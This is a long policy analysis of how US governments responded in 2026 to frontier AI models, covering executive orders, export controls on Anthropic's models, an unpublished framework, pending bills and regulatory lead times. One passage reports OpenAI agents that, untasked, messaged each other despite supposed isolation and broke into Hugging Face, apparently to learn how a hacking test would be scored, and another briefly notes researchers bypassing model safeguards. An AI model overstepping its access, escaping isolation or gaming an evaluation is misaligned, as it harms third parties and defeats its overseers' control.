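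This is a good argument against leaving the whole decision to the security agencies. In early June, Transformer noted reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos in offensive operations. The argument is weaker against limiting access for a few weeks, since every additional user is another possible source of leaks. The limit did not last long, and by early June Anthropic had added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing.

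The government was also slow to use the model for its own defence. On 10 June, 64 days after the announcement, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that technology leaders at federal agencies still had no clear direction on how to get access to Mythos and use it on their networks.

### The June executive order

By May the White House had drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 90 days before a wider release. The leaked draft that Gizmodo obtained was clearly voluntary, although The Next Web described the review as mandatory. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with AI executives invited to watch. He cancelled after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against it overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive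 Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to the American lead over China.

Twelve days later he signed a very similar order that cut the 90 days to 30. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set two main deadlines. Within 30 days, officials had to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Within 60 days, they had to do the following:

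- Develop a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.
- Design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model before everyone else.

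The order also states that this section does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Thirty days is probably long enough to test a model's hacking abilities, since the British AI Security Institute published its first results on Mythos within a week. It is too short for a trial like the eight-week laboratory one with novices, which would have fitted into the original 90 days. But the order's threshold covers only hacking, because the government was responding to the danger that had just appeared. A model that helped people make biological weapons without being unusually good at hacking would fall outside the definition.

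The order also ties early access to a planned release, so if a developer never plans to release a model, there is no date from which to count back the 30 days. Kasten considered the 30 days a reasonable compromise but thought the bigger question was what the government would learn about powerful models that companies use internally.

Other critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thought it gave officials more ways to control AI, even though the arrangement was described as voluntary. Ball was "fairly confident this is a mistake" because it prepared the way for a licensing system with secret rules. Sanders was right that the text was weak, since it does not require developers to do anything, but within two weeks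 the government had shown that it could compel them by other means.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received a directive barring it from giving either model to any foreign national. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

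The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter didn't explain the national security concern. It argued that no developer can completely prevent such workarounds, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

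Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. If so, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. These claims come from the company under restriction, and the government never published its side. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

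On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, dedicated staff, and computing power for testing.

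Officials may have found a real weakness and made Anthropic fix it, or they may have reacted to a false alarm and accepted a minor change as a reason to back down. The second explanation looks more likely if Anthropic's comparison with other models is accurate. The 18 days show that the government could restrict a model and reverse course quickly, which supports those who trust it to correct its mistakes. But they also show that it could cut off a product used by hundreds of millions of people without giving a public reason.

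*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, called the controls a stark contradiction of the June order. The two were legally compatible, because export controls rest on existing agency powers, which the order left untouched. But they conflicted in practice, because a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary program had just seen what the government could do to a company whose safeguards it found worrying.

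Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent and grounded in technical facts. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a bypass of safeguards is. The draft scale rates a bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first.

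### Whether the revoked reporting rules would have helped

Some experts think the government could have avoided this scramble. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* pointed out that President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, had required companies to share safety test results with the government, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. The Amazon researchers had found this kind of problem.

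The old rules probably wouldn't have made much difference to Fable 5. Anthropic says it worked before the launch with the American government, the British institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. So the government already had a good deal of information, but no agreed way to decide whether a particular bypass was serious. A source told Axios that a framework for judging severity might have prevented the export controls. A duty to report results wouldn't by itself have created such a framework.

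The claim is stronger for Mythos. If Anthropic had been required to report its test results while it was using the model internally, officials might have had about another month to prepare and more practice at reading such reports. What they could have done with the extra time depends on staff and money, and both were short. CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the agency needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. Kevin Frazier, of the Cato Institute and the University of Texas, told Axios that the government had failed to recruit and keep technical experts.

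Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, thought the administration was doing the right thing in the circumstances, "but we should never have been here". This is a fair criticism of the decision to revoke the reporting rules without replacing them. But it doesn't show that the more ambitious proposals of 2023 and 2024 would have helped, since the government's main problems in June were a lack of procedure and expertise.

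### The negotiated release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a preview to a small group of partners. The company had planned to open it to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a limited release, and OpenAI told officials which partners were taking part. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

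Altman told CNBC afterwards that it had been "a very productive process" and that both sides would learn how to do it better. What had happened to Anthropic gave him an obvious reason to be polite. But officials did handle this case better than the last one, having improved within a fortnight. They raised their concerns before the public had the model, so nobody lost a service they were already relying on, and the delay was well within the 30 days provided for in the June order.

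The Center for American Progress saw the same events as proof of "de facto licensing", because OpenAI had agreed to a request it had good reason to think it couldn't refuse. The White House denied this, saying it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. If the denial is true, the government delayed a major product without making a decision a court could review. If it's false, the administration was running a licensing system that its own order said it wasn't creating. Either way, other developers couldn't learn from the episode what standard their models would have to meet.

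The think tank politically opposes the administration, and some of its fears are hypothetical, such as a president giving his own party early access to a model before an election. It accepted that any president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. Like Anthropic, it wanted Congress to grant that power openly. It also wanted mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

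### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), it wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would begin using it. Officials reviewed the framework with technology companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in Fortune, wrote that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to Fortune (2026), the companies at the meeting had agreed to the framework by 6 August, but most of the industry still didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

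American agencies had produced a working arrangement for frontier models 116 days after the Mythos announcement, which was a success in terms of speed. The arrangement's quality is very hard for outsiders to judge because there is no text to examine.

There is a reasonable case for keeping part of it secret. A published test could show a hostile government what American officials know how to detect, and a developer could train its model to score just under a published threshold. The order therefore classified the benchmarking process, but not the framework itself, which policymakers had expected to see. An official told Axios that the White House didn't have to broadcast information to everyone "just because things are unclassified." Officials could have published the time limits, the procedure for disagreements and the rules on confidentiality without revealing anything about the tests.

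Secrecy also favours the companies that are consulted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while a smaller developer had to guess whether its next model would qualify. On the day of the meeting, Senate Democrats complained of "unpredictable" governance (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*).

In *Locked Down*, Leicht called these decisions "mad executive scrambles" and thought they were neither malicious nor planned. He wrote that the government often partly reverses them, but something usually remains, and each time the government gains a little more control and the public gets a little less information. The summer's events fit this description fairly well. The export controls ended after 18 days, but Anthropic's promises of early access remained, as did the expectation that a developer would consult the government before a major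 release. These arrangements are weaker than the ratchet Clark had warned about, because another president could drop them. Leicht still expected control to keep growing, and wanted Congress, civilian agencies and outside organisations to share it.

### Kimi K3 and the case for restraint

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on 27 July. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the result "concerning". He argued that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal approval of new models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He wrote that the rest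 of the world would not follow American rules, and that this was how to lose the AI race.

The American measures can't have led to Kimi K3. The government had delayed Fable 5 by 18 days and GPT-5.6 by 12, starting only in mid-June, and a frontier model takes much longer than that to develop. Sacks argues more convincingly that if reviews become slow and common, American developers will lose time that their Chinese rivals don't, and customers can switch.

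The model also makes release approvals less useful as protection, because American officials can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. If the diffusion lag is only a few months, holding back an American model delays access to similar capabilities by only that long. The delay may still be very useful if defenders spend it patching their systems, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing and of the clearinghouse in the June order. A short lag is therefore a reason to prefer measures that help defenders over permanent restrictions, and to adopt them early instead of waiting.

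It is uncertain how short the lag is, because a good score at building web pages is little evidence of skill at hacking. Ball wrote in the spring that Sacks had accepted in an interview that companies shouldn't offer models like Mythos to the public as soon as they were ready. In July Sacks still wanted the government to address risks "in a targeted way". He and Ball may therefore disagree with Anthropic less about Mythos than about whether a power to block it would be used only on models like it.

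### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. It was the most alarming event of the summer, and it did not involve a model release. METR, which investigated the incident, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had believed they were isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test would be scored.

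Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Rules that take effect at a model's release would have applied too late here, even if officials had enforced them perfectly. The June order offers no clear remedy either. It directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers, but it seems to be aimed at people who do so deliberately, not at a developer whose agents break in against its wishes. Officials had 12 days between OpenAI's discovery and the deadline for the framework. Because they kept the text private, outsiders don't know whether they changed it in that time.

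The incident was decisive for some legislators. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that agents hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage they could do. The senators wanted a vote on their bill for a federal program to test advanced AI. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported their letter on 15 September, 61 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. People who advise waiting had asked for this kind of evidence, an actual harm instead of a forecast. It changed what some people were willing to say, but it didn't get the bill a vote before the elections.

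### OpenAI's change of position

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wanted Congress to act before it adjourned and require testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. The rules would depend on a model's capabilities and apply only to the few companies at the frontier. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. He concluded that no first step would be perfect, but that "the greater risk now is waiting too long to take one".

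In the September article, Lehane's much-quoted phrase about reconsidering "in light of the recent jump in capabilities" referred to some of the state bills that OpenAI was now endorsing after earlier declining to, not to federal regulation. The company's view of federal rules had shifted more gradually. In June, Transformer reported, it had already proposed that CAISI be required to evaluate the most capable models, though without the power to approve or block them. The September article put more weight on urgency and on limits to development itself. Lehane cited the capabilities of OpenAI's new model, Astra, and early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

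OpenAI's proposal is modest support for the idea that new models can settle arguments, because a company with a great deal to lose from bad regulation saw what its own systems could do and asked for more rules. Sceptics explain the request by self-interest. In his statement on Kimi K3, Sacks had blamed calls for controls partly on companies seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competitors. OpenAI's proposal would exempt small developers, which makes that motive less likely, though a single national standard would still suit a large company better than many different state laws. OpenAI also made the proposal 51 days after learning what its agents had done to Hugging Face, when it could expect to be regulated and had an interest in helping to choose the rules.

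### Congress, the accord and the elections

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson were not persuaded. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He called the warnings about AI destroying humanity a hoax. Johnson said the next day that the companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). No bill had enough support to pass, and the House was about to leave for a six-week recess. Senator John Kennedy thought a broad AI bill was impossible before the elections and probably impossible in the weeks after them, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026).

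Trump had a point about existing power, since the export controls had shown how much the executive could do without a new law. But they had also shown the weakness of relying on that power. Officials had nothing more suitable for dealing with a flaw in a safeguard, so they used a tool designed to keep technology from foreigners.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The accord was public and covered more companies than the early talks on the framework, but it took 175 days to produce and sets no legal penalty for breaking it.

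Several bills would go further. They differ most in who would hold the power to act.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; block state laws on AI development for three years |
| Evaluation bill | Hawley and Blumenthal | Set up an Energy Department program to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
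| Kill-switch bill in the House | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a way to shut down powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use |
| Kill-switch bill in the Senate | Kennedy (Republican) | Require a shutdown switch that the companies control |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (independent) | Prohibit the development of superintelligence permanently |

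The history of the Frontier Act shows what can be lost or gained by waiting. Trahan and Obernolte published a 269-page draft of it in early June, under the name Great American AI Act. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and required frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Transformer called it the best AI safety bill yet. Many safety groups opposed it because it would also have stopped states from passing stricter laws on model development. Leicht thought the trade was worthwhile because the bill would have begun to build federal expertise and a better one might come too late.

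The bill's timing may have mattered more than its quality. According to Transformer, House Democrats didn't want to give the Republicans a success before the elections, and Republican leaders were sceptical too. Mythos had made the danger more visible, but it hadn't changed either party's reasons to delay.

On 3 November the Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Trahan then began reworking her bill, possibly without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement.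 People who opposed the June draft may get the better bill they hoped for. If so, they will have waited at least seven months, until the new Congress meets in January, with no federal safety law in force.

In November, the AI policy moving fastest in Congress was a proposal to limit chip exports, which had little to do with what any model could do. Leaders of both parties backed adding the limits to the annual defence bill after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and the company's sales to China. Supporters of the limits had a bill that Congress was going to take up anyway and a dispute that was easy to explain, while frontier safety had neither. House members from both parties did set up a caucus on AI safety to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction, but a caucus can't impose duties on anyone.

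By 4 December, AP reported, the leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Legislators hadn't agreed on which of these to adopt, whether to override state laws, or whether to create a Senate committee for AI. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and states were pressuring Congress.

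Eight months without a law isn't unusually slow for Congress. Solender pointed to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that passed with support from both parties after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The infrastructure law came ten months after the attack and the semiconductor law 18 months after it. The new majority will also face a president who has opposed restrictions on the industry. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat votes in favor. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and around 30 Republican members of the House.

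## How long it takes to make rules and put them into force

If Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, the vote will account for only part of the lead time. Before the vote, someone has to recognise the problem and draft a text. Afterwards, officials usually have to write detailed rules, agree on technical standards and hire people to enforce them. They then have to bring a first case, and the company they accuse may take them to court.

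### Which stages can overlap

Suppose drafting a law takes 6 months, passing it takes 9, writing technical standards takes 18 and hiring staff takes 12. Done one after another, these stages take 45 months. If the standards and the hiring both start when the law passes, the total falls to 33. If both start on the first day, everything is ready after 18 months, but some of the early work is wasted if the law fails or changes.

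Some steps can't start until earlier ones are finished. Regulators can't enforce a duty that doesn't exist yet, auditors can't check a company against an unwritten standard, and a new office can't recruit without a budget. The first penalty also comes some time after the duties begin. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applied from May 2018, and campaigners complained about Google within days. The French regulator fined the company €50 million eight months later, and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020.

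A court challenge may add nothing to the lead time, because a rule often stays in force while judges consider the case. But if they suspend the rule, the challenge can delay it by years or block it permanently.

### What real cases took

The table gives durations in months, rounded separately, so the parts don't always add up to the total. A duty counts as enforceable once someone can penalise a company for ignoring it. California's count starts when SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024 and includes the veto. For comparison, the table also covers the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement on ozone-destroying chemicals, and a federal silica dust rule issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

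| Rule | First official plan or scientific warning to proposal | Proposal to enactment | Enactment to enforceable duties | Proposal to enforceable duties | After enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 14 | 38 | 26 | 63 | Code of practice after 13 months, duties after 14, power to fine after 26 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | 14 | 38 | 42 | 79 | Standards late; start postponed by 16 months, to December 2027 |
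| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 14 | 38 | 50 | 87 | Start postponed by 12 months, to August 2028 |
| California, SB 1047 and then SB 53 | not counted | 20 | 3 | 23 | Duties began in January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | not counted | 9 | 12 | 22 | Amendment after 3 months, first full-time hire after 9, registration portal after 11 |
| Illinois, audits under SB 315 | not counted | 5 | 18 | 23 | Audits begin in January 2028 |
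| Montreal Protocol | 129 | 30 | 21 | 51 | In force after 15 months, first limits 6 months later |
| OSHA rule on silica dust (construction) | about 190 | 30 | 18 | 48 | Court upheld the rule after 21 months |

The three state laws took almost the same total time to pass and come into force. The time to pass them fell from 20 months in California to 9 in New York and 5 in Illinois, while the wait between enactment and coming into force grew from 3 months to 12 and then 18.

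Later states were faster partly because they could copy earlier laws. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. California had to work out more of its approach itself. Governor Newsom asked for an expert report in September 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues delivered a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June.

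The time between enactment and taking effect grew because the later laws require more. California's law mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and several of them already had such frameworks. Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits by independent third parties, so someone has to define an adequate audit. An audit rule therefore needs much longer to take effect than a disclosure rule, which can start within a few months.

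Illinois's SB 315 was introduced in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation was introduced*. An Illinois General Assembly *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* later replaced the entire text with the AI act. The fairer starting date is therefore 3 February 2026, when the same senator filed an earlier AI safety bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). Only a yearly disclosure statement and a ban on false statements start in 2027, the year some summaries give for the law taking effect. The frameworks, incident reports and audits start in 2028, as National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* sets out.

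A law can also change behaviour before anyone can enforce it. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a voluntary governance framework designed to fit all three state laws, Mondaq reports. But OpenAI had endorsed the bill, and a company that opposed a law would have less reason to comply early.

#### Starting with the wrong draft

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators developed the rules for these models during the negotiations, largely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They could move quickly because a bill was already under negotiation, and the Act became law about 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

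Both sides of the timing dispute can use this history. Those who want to start early can argue that having a draft already in progress, even one aimed at older technology, helped Europe regulate the new one. Those who prefer to wait can reply that the original high-risk rules, written before anyone had used ChatGPT, are the part the EU has had to postpone.

#### How long recognition can take

In the two older cases, moving from recognising the problem to proposing a rule took far longer than any other stage. Chemists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants and aerosol gases could destroy ozone. Governments agreed to cooperate in 1985 but set no limits, and the table lists that agreement as the proposal. OSHA first included a silica rule in its plans in 1997 and proposed one in 2013. That was slow even for OSHA, whose standards had taken more than seven years on average, according to a 2012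 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

A change of president can also stop a federal rulemaking. President Biden signed his AI order in October 2023, and the Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a permanent reporting rule for developers. President Trump rescinded the order four months after that proposal, before the department had completed the rule.

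### Technical standards

A legislature can write one sentence requiring a developer to manage catastrophic risk "appropriately". Engineers, auditors and judges then need to know what "appropriately" means for a particular model.

A company that follows an officially recognised technical standard is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023, a year before the Act became law, so that the work could run in parallel with lawmaking. The bodies still missed their April 2025 deadline. Without standards, companies would have had to guess how to comply, and the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The new dates took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

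For general-purpose models, a code of practice served as a quicker substitute. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Even so, it came out in July 2025, only about three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

The same difficulty came up in Illinois, where TechNet, an industry group, objected that an AI accountability bill would require auditors to make highly subjective judgements about safety "without established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails". The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Legislators kept the audits but moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. That was a reasonable compromise if people use the extra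 year to write standards, but otherwise the same objection will return in 2028.

Governments can speed this stage up to some extent. In September 2026 Newsom ordered California officials to accelerate a system for independently auditing the safety of AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). But an order can't produce the science needed to measure a dangerous capability. If researchers don't agree on how to measure it, a committee that finishes sooner may just adopt a bad method.

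### Expert staff

Even a small regulator can take months to set up. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she promised an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). Nine months later, she announced its first full-time employee, a deputy director, with 102 days left before enforcement was due to begin (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

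The office will receive incident reports within 72 hours and quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, some of these cover models that developers use only internally. These are useful, but someone has to be able to tell whether a reassuring assessment is misleading.

New York ran several steps in parallel. While the office was hiring, legislators passed an amendment that brought the law closer to California's, and Hochul signed it in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that in November the state opened a registration portal and launched an evaluation centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit the same month, 45 days before the law was due to take effect.

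The federal government has had an AI testing body, now called CAISI, since 2023 but has given it little money. Congress provided $10 million in each of three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A federal loan spread over two years brought CAISI's 2026 budget to about $15 million. New York set aside $10.4 million to carry out one state law, slightly more than Congress gave CAISI in each of those three years, if the figure in Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, is correct.

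The Institute for Progress, or IFP, built its estimate of $84 million a year by costing each task that the administration's AI Action Plan gives to CAISI. It consulted evaluation organisations and compared staffing with that of the British institute. Other proposals are in the same range:

| Source of the figure | Yearly budget for CAISI |
|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | about $15 million |
| House bill to put CAISI into law | $20 million |
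| IFP's limited version | $26 million |
| The president's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's fully equipped version | $84 million |
| Jay Obernolte, the House bill's sponsor | closer to $100 million |

FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious centre that would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. All the higher estimates come from people who want a stronger CAISI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The size of the shortage also depends on what the centre should do. IFP thinks its limited version could run basic evaluations of the main risks, and the administration's request would pay for that. But officials prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos.

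Even with more money, CAISI would need time to hire. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. If CAISI spent the whole $69 million gap on such employees, it would need to find almost 200 of them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that these experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested bringing them in for temporary "tours of duty". Kevin Frazier told Axios that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government.

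A November 2026 survey of state technology officials also found that three-quarters of respondents considered insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget, StateScoop reports. These officials mostly oversee how their own governments use AI, so the survey provides little evidence about a state's ability to assess a frontier model.

### Legislative calendars

A legislature may be willing to act but lack the time. In March 2026, before the Mythos announcement, David Sacks said Congress could pass an AI law with support from both parties within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) reported that by April, members faced a crowded agenda, including the Iran war and government funding. An article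 that Ted Lieu's office reproduced on its website noted that most lawmaking in an election year is over by August.

After that, the best chance is usually to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, but even this often fails. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* reports that supporters of overriding state AI laws tried it with the defence bill in autumn 2025 and lost. A commenter under an a16z newsletter, writing from Europe, compared such bills to the EU's simplification packages. The package that postponed the high-risk duties took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, so the EU can legislate fairly quickly when the change is narrow and a deadline is close.

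All pending bills in Congress also lapse every two years, when a new Congress meets. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved the bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass by early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Some groups are already appealing to the next Congress. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported one such appeal from the Chamber of Progress two days after the elections.

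State legislative calendars also affect how soon rules can be made. The regular sessions in New York and Illinois normally end around the start of June. California's ends on 31 August in even-numbered years and around mid-September in odd-numbered ones. If a model caused widespread alarm in October, all three regular sessions would be over, and the next ones would start in January.

Mythos appeared at a much more convenient time for Illinois. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and the legislature finished passing SB 315 on 27 May, 50 days later. Whether or not the announcement influenced the vote, which was 110–0 in the House, legislators could vote that quickly because they were in session and had been working on a text since February.

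### Emergency powers

Emergency powers avoid most of these delays by using existing laws. The Commerce Department could restrict Fable 5 three days after its launch because Congress had long ago given it the power to control exports, though that power was poorly suited to dealing with a flaw in a safeguard.

OSHA can issue rules quickly in an emergency, but the courts can block them. In September 2021 President Biden announced that large employers would have to make their workers get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take regular tests. OSHA issued an emergency rule 57 days later. Its silica rule had taken 30 months to get from proposal to final version. But the Supreme Court blocked the emergency rule 69 days after it was issued, because a majority thought that OSHA's power over workplace dangers didn't extend to a general public health measure. The silica rule was already in force when the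 appeals court upheld it.

Ball's most dramatic example in Hyperdimensional is a seizure of frontier developers' property under the Defense Production Act, but Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. When Ball wrote, the act still allowed a president to put government orders ahead of other customers', direct scarce materials and demand information from companies. A president might find another law that permits a seizure, but judges can also react quickly. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later.

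Emergency powers are also limited by what officials are able to do. Officials can call a meeting immediately, but to understand a model they need people who can test it. Within days of the Mythos announcement, the White House had set up a task force and financial officials had called in the heads of banks. Yet weeks later, according to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model.

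The federal government can also act against state rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states over AI laws the agencies considered "onerous" and to restrict some of those states' federal funding, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). New York kept preparing for January 2027 despite the order. If a court suspends one of the state laws, that law's lead time will be longer than the table shows.

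### The pandemic comparison

Ball's example of the pandemic is the best evidence that lead times can become much shorter in an emergency. Several American measures in 2020 took days or weeks.

| Measure | Time taken | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Entry ban on most foreign travellers who had recently been in China | 2 days from announcement to effect | Immigration law from 1952 and border officers |
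| California's stay-at-home order | 15 days after the governor declared an emergency | A state emergency law from 1970 |
| The CARES Act, about $2 trillion in economic aid | 14 days after the president declared a national emergency; first payments to households about 2 weeks later | A tax agency with people's incomes and bank details |
| First vaccine authorisation | 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome | Years of research on related viruses, experienced trial centres and a 2004 law on emergency authorisation |

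Major legislation does not always take years. Congress wrote and passed the CARES Act, an enormous law, in about two weeks because almost everyone agreed that there was an emergency. Congress might act as quickly on AI if a model caused a disaster on a similar scale.

But the fast measures mostly banned activities or sent people money, and they relied on decades-old institutions. Where those institutions were weak, the measures were cruder. Members of Congress had wanted to replace a share of each unemployed worker's lost wages, but many state computer systems couldn't calculate that quickly. Every recipient got the same extra $600 a week instead, and many received more than they had earned in their jobs.

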